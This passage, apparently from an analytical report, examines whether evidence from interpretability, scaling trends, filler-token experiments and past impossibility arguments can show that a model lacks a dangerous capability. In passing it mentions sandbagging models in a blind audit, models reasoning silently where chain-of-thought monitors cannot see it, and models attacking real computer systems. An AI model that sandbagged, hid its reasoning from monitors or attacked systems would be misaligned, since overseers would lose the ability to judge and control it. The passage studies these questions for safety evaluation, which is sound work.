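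A reconstruction error of 21.7% does not mean that researchers understand 78.3% of what the model can do. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq discussed an older kind of feature dictionary. He wrote that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The dictionary could therefore have left out most of what made the model better than a much weaker one, and a dangerous ability is most likely to be part of that advantage.

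The tools are improving, which means earlier searches missed things. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version from October that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Searches that found nothing with the original lens would now be worth repeating.

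How much an unsuccessful search should count depends on how often such searches miss. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before anyone looks, that the mechanism is there, and let $m$ be the chance that the search misses it if it is. If researchers never mistake something else for the mechanism, then after they find nothing, the probability that it is there is

$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the prior probability that the model has the capability, $\pi$, is 50%, and a search for the mechanism finds nothing. If the search misses three quarters of such mechanisms ($m$ = 75%), the probability falls only to 43%. If it misses 1%, the probability falls to about 1%. Researchers could estimate $m$ by planting abilities in copies of a model and asking colleagues to find them. The blind audit of sandbagging models, in which probes were little help, was a similar exercise. The share of prompts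 that circuit tracing explains does not measure $m$, because a mechanism invisible on one prompt may be obvious on another.

### Looking for the wrong mechanism

Even a thorough search can fail if researchers don't know what the mechanism looks like. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the answer while others compute its last digit, and the two together give 95. A researcher who searched for the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one would have found no trace of it, even though the model adds correctly. Asking the model would not have helped either, because its explanation described the schoolbook method.

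Mechanisms also have uses that their labels don't cover. The feature that handles adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, and in academic citations, where it helped predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. An ability such as finding flaws in software may consist mostly of general parts that researchers wouldn't label as hacking. This would fit Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking ability despite the filtering.

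Models also usually have more than one way to reach an answer. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude worked out that the state was Texas and then that its capital was Austin, but it also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated. A component may therefore be able to produce an answer even if ablating it leaves that answer unchanged. If ablating it does change the answer, the model may still have another way to do the task on a different prompt.

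### Skills that don't show in the output

Fine-tuning can make a skill appear lost when its mechanism is still there. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined networks before and after fine-tuning on artificial tasks with explicit rules. Fine-tuning usually left the underlying skills unchanged and added what they call a wrapper, a minimal transformation on top of a skill that made it seem different. When they fine-tuned a network again on a task where the hidden skill was useful, the skill came back within a few training steps.

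A little unrelated fine-tuning also undid circuit breaking. To argue from internals that a capability is absent, researchers therefore have to show that the mechanism is missing from the weights. If they show only that it isn't affecting the output, someone may be able to restore it with very little fine-tuning, which almost any realistic $R$ includes.

A skill can also start to form before it affects test scores. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It saw 30% of the possible pairs in training and quickly memorised them. It did badly on new pairs for thousands more passes through the training data, then improved abruptly.

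Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network did the task by representing each number with sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combining them using trigonometric identities. They then removed those frequencies from the network's output at earlier stages of training. From about 1,400 passes onwards, this increasingly harmed performance on the pairs it had memorised, so the network was already coming to rely on the general method. Its performance on new pairs began to improve sharply only at about 9,400 passes.

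A test after 5,000 training passes would have suggested that the network could not add new pairs of numbers and was not learning to. People examining its internals could see that it was learning, but only if they already knew the method it would end up using. An evaluator who examines a half-trained model for a dangerous ability usually has no finished version to compare it with.

### Proofs that cover the unexplained parts

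Researchers don't have to explain every part of a model if they can prove a limit on what the unexplained parts could do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and its task was to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time.

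The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so nearly all of the attention goes to the largest. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The programs treat anything the explanation leaves out as reducing accuracy as much as it possibly could.

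| Proof | What it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, since it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, which leave only inputs with at most three different numbers to check | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | Also the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) |
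| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic shortcut | The same | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

Because it drew on an understanding of the mechanism, the cubic proof needed about four million times less computation than brute force, and its bound was less than five percentage points weaker. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), more faithful explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs. The proofs therefore also measure how good an explanation is, much more rigorously than circuit tracing does.

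These are the best results so far for a claim that a network's internals rule something out, but they guarantee that a network can do something. An inability claim needs a limit in the other direction. The method allows for that, because researchers can score failures instead of successes. If a proof guarantees a failure rate of at least $b$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{success}] \le 1-b$$

The program would then have to assume that every unexplained part helps the network as much as it can.

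But this would still limit only an average over inputs, like the bound from a run of failed tests. To prove that the network fails on every one of 16.8 million equally likely inputs, researchers would have to get the upper bound on success below one in 16.8 million. The cubic proof does not account for about 770,000 inputs that the networks get right. A gap that size hardly matters in a guarantee of good performance, but it would matter in a proof that a capability is absent, because an attacker needs only one input that works.

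Such proofs are much harder for larger models. GPT-2 accepts about $10^{4{,}800}$ different full-length prompts, so checking every one is impossible. Shorter proofs rely on approximations, and Gross and colleagues found that the errors were hard to bound even in a one-layer network. When they approximated three of the network's matrices separately, each approximation was good, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They speculate that in many networks there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their networks also lacked the feed-forward network that each layer of a language model has in addition to attention.

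One proposal is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. These estimates may predict performance well, but a claim that a model lacks a capability must also cover the unusual prompts an attacker looks for. A proof based on a model's weights also applies only to those weights, whereas the theorems about circuit depth hold for any weights. Developers could redo the proof after each round of their own fine-tuning, but not for every version that somebody else could make.

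### Whether interpretability could certify a model

Some researchers expect interpretability to do much more in the future than it can now. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that developers can currently find a way around a model's safeguards only by trying it. Amodei argues that if developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". A complete list of a model's dangerous knowledge would also show which dangerous knowledge it lacks.

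The case for optimism became stronger in 2026. Researchers had turned to feature dictionaries because single neurons often seemed to have several unrelated functions. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. In an early image model, nearly all neurons in the last layer had seemed impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If so, they could study the network directly, without the errors that a dictionary introduces.

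testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises this work but asks how far it applies beyond the prompts that Goodfire studied. One of the company's findings is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations makes a model only 2.9% worse at predicting text. That is good evidence that a few strong activations do most of the work on ordinary text. But a dangerous ability that the model uses once in a million prompts would barely affect that average, so it could depend on the activations that Goodfire removed. Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't show what thousands of them can do together.

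Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, once believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he has changed his mind. His paper *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) is mainly about detecting hidden intentions, but one of its objections applies equally to abilities. He writes that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but that proving a network contains no circuit for deception seems incredibly hard: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He doesn't know whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model.

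One commenter on Nanda's post proposed a way around the problem: if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. This is clever because it replaces a claim about what the original model lacks with a claim about a new system built from known parts. But the replacement models of 2025 gave a different next token than the original about half the time. Another commenter knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Another reply pointed out that a dictionary's features may not mean quite what researchers think, so the new system could still contain things nobody had noticed.

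Nanda still wants developers to combine interpretability with tests and chain-of-thought monitoring, because it is less likely to make the same errors as those methods. He also admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. An unsuccessful search for a capability inside a model can therefore make a low test score more believable, especially if researchers have shown that the same search finds planted abilities, but it can't support a claim of inability alone.

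Two leading interpretability teams now give less priority to understanding networks completely, which would be needed to show from a model's internals that it lacks a capability. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

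One reason for the change is that models are doing more of their reasoning silently. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including attacks on real computer systems. Researchers investigating these cases already know that the model misbehaved and are looking for the cause, so they don't have to prove that anything is absent.

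## Abilities that appear with scale or further training

Developers replace their models every few months, and a claim that was true of one model can be false of the next. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example of the task, even the largest version did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, partly because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's later model PaLM, which also reads from left to right, did better than guessing when Google scaled it from 62 billion weights to 540 billion.

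The suggestion about GPT-3 was a tentative structural argument. Its premise linking structure to ability rested mainly on one model's failure, which was weak evidence about left-to-right models in general. A claim based on a failed test should therefore include the model's name and the test date.

### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They measure size by the number of weights or by training compute, which they count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations such as an addition). For an emergent ability, a chart of score against size is flat at about the level of guessing, then rises steeply.

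Wei and colleagues charted language models' scores on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, in a model with 13 billion weights. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did not jump until about $10^{23}$ FLOP and 68 billion weights. Wei and colleagues stress that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better training data may lower it.

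Some elicitation techniques also work only above a certain scale. Asking for a chain of thought did not improve LaMDA models' answers to mathematics word problems until training compute reached about $10^{23}$ FLOP. An evaluator who tried it on a smaller model would have concluded that it was useless, and might have left it out of the tests on the next model.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has $k$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and an answer counts only if every step is right. Then

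$$\text{score}=q^{k}$$

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Steps right, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but the last column on its own shows almost no change and then a jump. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 tasks in a test and being recorded as scoring zero.

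Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the steps are not independent, but GPT-3's results fitted the formula well. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, its scores on multiplication and addition rose smoothly with size. With enough extra test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option most likely.

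### What later work has settled

Partial credit can make a wrong answer look nearly right. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that Wei and colleagues found a few tasks, such as translating from phonetic spelling, where the score jumped even with partial credit.

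Some later experiments also found jumps under continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, or with a larger model, memorisation suddenly began. This could matter for filtered training data, because a larger model might learn a great deal from a small amount of text that the filter missed, even if a smaller model learned nothing from it.

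By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), whom Berti and colleagues also discuss, compared more than 5,000 open models on twelve benchmarks and found gradual, uneven trends with no sharp jumps.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that fits both results. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then tested the networks on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The groups remained when they used a continuous measure of error. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size, so a researcher who trains only one network at each size may see a jump where an average over many would show a smooth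 curve.

They found the same pattern in a small Qwen language model. They made eighty copies, randomized the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output layer, and trained the copies further on news articles mixed with exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored near zero. A version three times the size learned the format every time.

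These results are a serious problem for arguments from architecture and training data, because both were the same in every run. Anyone arguing from those two facts would have to reach the same conclusion about every run, and someone who concluded that the network could not add 40-digit numbers would be wrong about those that succeeded. One failed run is also poor evidence of the minimum size a task requires. Successful adders first appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded.

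Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear within a single training run. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models with saved copies from throughout training, and ten random seeds at each size. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. The rest learned it abruptly, at very different points in training, and larger models usually learned it earlier.

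The change coincided with a few attention heads learning which tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the last saved copy that had failed, it could do most of what the later one could. So the failing model already had nearly all the necessary parts. The experiments used single prompts and models of at most 410 million weights, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading model to check whether the same thing happens there.

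All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but some abrupt changes are real, at least in individual training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists with a different metric, prompt and subset of questions, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have not checked for a mechanism behind most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

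### Whether anyone gets a warning

If a jump comes from the scoring, evaluators can predict it. A developer who measures accuracy on each step of the ten-step task sees it rise from 50% to 60% to 70% in successive models, and can work out that the next model may complete the whole task about one time in ten. This requires breaking the dangerous task into steps and grading each one, which is more work than recording a pass or a fail. The forecast can also be wrong if a new model finds a route that skips some steps.

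If the jump is real, scores may not rise beforehand to give warning. A structural argument that cites the current failure as support, like the one about GPT-3, will then stop being true with some later model, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Du and colleagues (2024) found that scores on several benchmarks began to rise only once a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. Tracking that loss might therefore give some warning of new abilities. But Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models predicted text equally well and differed greatly in what they could do.

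Arguments that do not rely on an observed failure, such as those based on depth theorems or a missing internet connection, do not become outdated in this way.

### Filler tokens

Gemini 3 Pro was better at combining facts without writing anything down when there was meaningless text between the question and its answer. This is a clear example of a new ability in an old type of architecture. In 2023, researchers replaced models' written reasoning with rows of dots and found no benefit. A year later, others showed that small transformers could learn to use such dots, but only with training designed for the purpose. So the architecture already allowed this ability, but ordinary training had not yet produced it.

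Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested newer models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and required them to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. When the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer, it got 51%, and five copies of the problem worked equally well. Models released before 2024 had gained nothing from filler. Claude Opus 3, released in 2024, was the first to benefit measurably, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone noticed it.

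Three hundred filler tokens give a model 300 more places to look up facts, hold intermediate results and work on parts of the problem in parallel. They do not give it more steps in a row, because a result can return to the bottom layer only as a token, and the filler tokens are the same whatever the model has worked out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth to count such steps. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood later proposed a variant, under which adding 300 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt raises the depth of a 60-layer model from 4,740 to 4,800, because attention has slightly longer sums to compute. With 300 tokens of real reasoning, the model could go through all its layers another 300 times, each time using what it had just written.

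Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found this kind of work inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Adding dots after the question raised DeepSeek's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared at the positions of the dots, in the same order of layers as when the model answered without dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to spread one forward pass over more positions. When the researchers replaced what the model had stored at the dots with what it had stored there for a different question, the answer often changed, so the model was using those positions.

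Extra computation may not be the whole explanation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models and found that filler produced gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the type of filler. But in one multiplication test, the filler still helped when they cut off its access to the question. It couldn't have been used to do the multiplication, so it must have helped in some other way.

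Negative results with filler have also been unreliable. Greenblatt found no clear gain from filler for DeepSeek V3 on generated arithmetic problems, but Brauer and colleagues used it to nearly double the model's score on equations. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68%. An evaluator who tried only one task and one kind of filler could easily have concluded that these models do not benefit from extra tokens.

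### One model, a family or a method

Greenblatt's tests of OpenAI's models on the arithmetic problems show why a claim has to specify how many models it covers.

| Model | Problem given once | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |

The claim that GPT-4 gains nothing from repeats of an arithmetic problem is about one frozen model, so only a better prompt, tool or round of fine-tuning could prove it wrong. The same claim about OpenAI's models is about a family. It held for five models in a row and failed with the sixth, which had nearly the same name as the fifth. The same claim about transformers is about a method, and it was already false when the fifth OpenAI model failed to benefit, because Claude models had been benefiting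 for some time. A single success by any developer can refute a claim about a method, so establishing one requires something like a theorem, no matter how many models have failed.

People often test a frozen model and then state the result as a claim about a model family or a method. Developers can make the same mistake if they keep relying on a safety case while releasing updated versions of the model.

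### Safety margins and expiry dates

A developer who wants a claim to cover upcoming models has to leave a safety margin between what its best model can do now and the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. How wide it should be depends on the pace of progress and the time until the next assessment. Let $H$ be the best model's time horizon, $H_d$ the dangerous level, $d$ the time in which horizons double and $t$ the time until someone tests again. The claim should last that long if

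$$H\cdot 2^{t/d} < H_d$$

Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons on METR's tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a developer judges that a model could carry out a dangerous project once its horizon reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks. The table gives the longest horizon its best model can have today. For comparison, the last column uses METR's earlier doubling time of about seven months, for 2019 to 2025.

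| Time until next assessment | Limit if horizons double every 3.6 months | Limit if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 49 hours |

A developer who set the margin for a yearly review based on the older pace would have accepted a model with a horizon of 49 hours. At the current pace, its successors would reach 160 hours in a little over six months.

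The measurement may also be wrong. Allowing for ErnestScribbler's possible 2.3-fold error reduces the six-month limit from 50 hours to 22. The same calculation shows how long a claim will hold. A measured horizon of 40 hours is two doublings below 160 hours, or 7.2 months at the current pace. If the model's true horizon is 2.3 times as long, the claim holds for less than three months.

For a single frozen model, the developer should instead allow for how quickly people find better ways to prompt and equip it, as the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues does. METR's trend does not measure this.

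Even for a family of models, the trend is only an average. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours to about 12. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have risen to only about 8. The estimate for the newer model was very uncertain, however. The pace also depends on the ability. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so 3.6 months may be wrong for persuasion or laboratory work.

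Reasoning without a chain of thought seemed to be improving much more slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates GPT-5.5's horizon for such reasoning at about three minutes, with a doubling time of roughly a year since 2019. On that trend, a developer who reassessed every six months would need a margin of only 1.4 times. But GPT-6 Astra then solved problems about seven times as long as those solved by any earlier model the AI Security Institute had tested, an increase that would have taken nearly three years on the earlier trend.

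A margin is also misleading if the developer measures it with an all-or-nothing score. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 90%, the share of ten-step tasks it completes rises from 0.1% to 35%, so the low score makes the earlier model look further from the ability than it is. If the ability appears abruptly, a low score doesn't show that the next model will lack it, and the developer has to keep testing throughout each new training run.

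## Past claims of impossibility and how they fared

Since the 1960s, researchers have argued that neural networks can't do certain things because of how they are designed or trained. Many of these arguments are now old enough to check. Most have the same three premises: the system has some property, nothing with that property can do the task, and the system will keep the property. When such an argument has failed, one can usually tell which premise was wrong.

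### Perceptrons

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed a simple network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. It cannot compute XOR, which means answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, the four possible inputs require

$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

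The two middle conditions give $w_1+w_2>2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1+w_2>\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. XOR is PARITY with two inputs, and Minsky and Papert also proved more generally that a perceptron that weighs the outputs of many detectors cannot compute PARITY unless at least one detector receives every input.

The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover networks with another layer between the inputs and the output. In such a network, one unit can detect whether at least one input is on, and another whether both are. The output unit answers 1 if the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew about networks with more layers, but judged intuitively that extending the work to them would be sterile. They called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

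In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with intermediate layers could learn XOR through backpropagation, a training method that is still standard. The third premise failed because researchers moved on from single-layer networks. Minsky and Papert's judgement about deeper networks was also wrong, but they had never offered a proof of it.

### Rules that apply to anything

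Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity in a 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They explained it by saying that the mind builds both thoughts from the same symbols by the same rules. Nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees that a network that can represent the first sentence can also represent the second. They concluded that networks could not explain systematicity unless they implemented a system of symbols and rules.

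This argument was about explanation more than ability, and it was compatible with a network learning to implement rules. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a more testable argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

One of Marcus's examples was a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which all end in 0. When given 1111, it output 1110. This error came from the network's structure. Each output unit learned its own weights, so training on the other digits could not help the unit for the last digit, which had never been trained on an example where it should output 1.

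Transformers apply the same weights at every position, so one that learns to copy a symbol in one place can often copy it in another. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small artificial languages. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did, though not in every kind of test.

The argument about copying failed on its third premise, as the one about perceptrons had. Marcus's broader claim has held up better. Kraus and colleagues, for example, found that transformers still struggle with problems longer than those in their training data. But "tend to break down" is too general to predict which tasks a model will fail, so it can't support a claim that a model is unable to do a particular task.

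### A bound that ruled nothing out

Another argument came from statistical learning theory. The VC dimension of a type of model, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that it can divide into two classes in every possible way. If a type of model has VC dimension $d$ and trains on $m$ examples, then with high probability

$$\text{error on new examples}\;\lesssim\;\text{error on training examples}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

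leaving out constants and logarithms. A large network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, many researchers took this as a reason to expect large networks to memorise their training data and do badly on anything new. Few stated it as an impossibility, but it encouraged them to use smaller models or other methods.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this expectation in 2016 with a network of about 1.6 million weights and 50,000 small photographs. The network could learn the training labels perfectly even when the researchers had assigned them at random, so it could memorise almost anything. Yet when they trained it on the correct labels, without the usual precautions against memorising, it classified about 86% of new photographs correctly.

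If $d$ is about 1.6 million, the last term of the formula is about 5.7, which allows an error rate of 570%. The theorem was true of this network but did not show how well it would perform. Showing that a network cannot do a task requires a lower limit on its error rate, and the theory provides one only for the least favourable data. The bridging premise failed because it equated the lack of a guarantee with a prediction of failure.

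### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can reply in place of one of them. But when the other person asks how to build a coconut catapult or fight off a bear with sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words with any objects.

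They inferred that a language model cannot learn meaning if it is trained on form alone, that is, on text without access to anything the text is about. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate.

They also made a more concrete claim in an appendix. GPT-2 gave no sensible answer when they asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". In May 2020, two months before they presented the paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error when the prompt included worked examples.

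The claim about arithmetic failed on the bridging premise because Bender and Koller underestimated what text can teach. Web pages contain a huge number of sums, and learning to add helps a model predict the answers.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument is harder to refute. An octopus that had read only small talk probably couldn't give good advice about catapults or bears, but a language model has read about both. Many later models also learn from images, people's ratings and the results of running code, so they are not the "pure" models in the argument. No test of a model's answers could settle whether it grasps meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. A safety case doesn't have to settle that, because dangerous instructions work whether or not the model grasps their meaning.

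### Errors that compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, the probability that an answer is entirely correct is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun adds on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

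The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged in an interview that independence was a strong assumption. The assumption about recovery matters even more. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proved a more general result that includes a chance of recovery. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ if everything is right so far, and puts an earlier error right with probability $c$. The chance $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps is then

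$$s_n=(1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1}+c\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{c}{c+\epsilon}$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the results are:

| Chance of recovery at each step | Right after 100 steps | Right after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

Even a small chance of recovery therefore stops the decline. Dziri and colleagues thought $c$ would usually be negligible because they took it to be the chance of reaching the right value by luck after a mistake, but a model that checks its work can have a much higher $c$.

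*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are also concentrated in the few key tokens where the model has a real choice, because the context largely determines the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and almost no risk elsewhere, it is right about 82% of the time.

Results since 2024 do not fit LeCun's formula, which implies that longer answers should be worse. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token allowances usually raised scores. LeCun's slides also list reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models are not good for. Lindsey and colleagues have since shown a model planning its rhymes, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

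These models still write one token at a time, so it was the bridging premise that failed. LeCun has not changed his mind, though, and repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The paper *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) again analyses how errors accumulate, but explicitly assumes that later tokens do not undo earlier errors.

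### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Dziri and colleagues had also run experiments, testing models on tasks that require combining many simple steps, such as multiplying long numbers or working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, it was right only 4% of the time with four-digit numbers. It solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five.

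To find out whether the models only needed more training examples, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions didn't fix this, and neither did continuing to train long after the model's scores had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one version of the experiment.

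"Faith and Fate: Limits of Transformers on Compositionality" concluded that transformers match patterns from their training data instead of learning a general method. As evidence, it reported that a fine-tuned model's correct answers tended to involve chains of steps that appeared more often in its training data. In one group of multiplications, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working, which suggests that the model had remembered the answer or guessed it from surface patterns.

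The experiments were careful but covered only a few models and training methods. In later work described in Quanta, Tom Goldstein and colleagues gave a transformer extra information about the position of each digit. After training on 20-digit numbers, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without that information. Addition is easier than multiplication, but the result shows that transformers don't inevitably fail to generalise to longer numbers.

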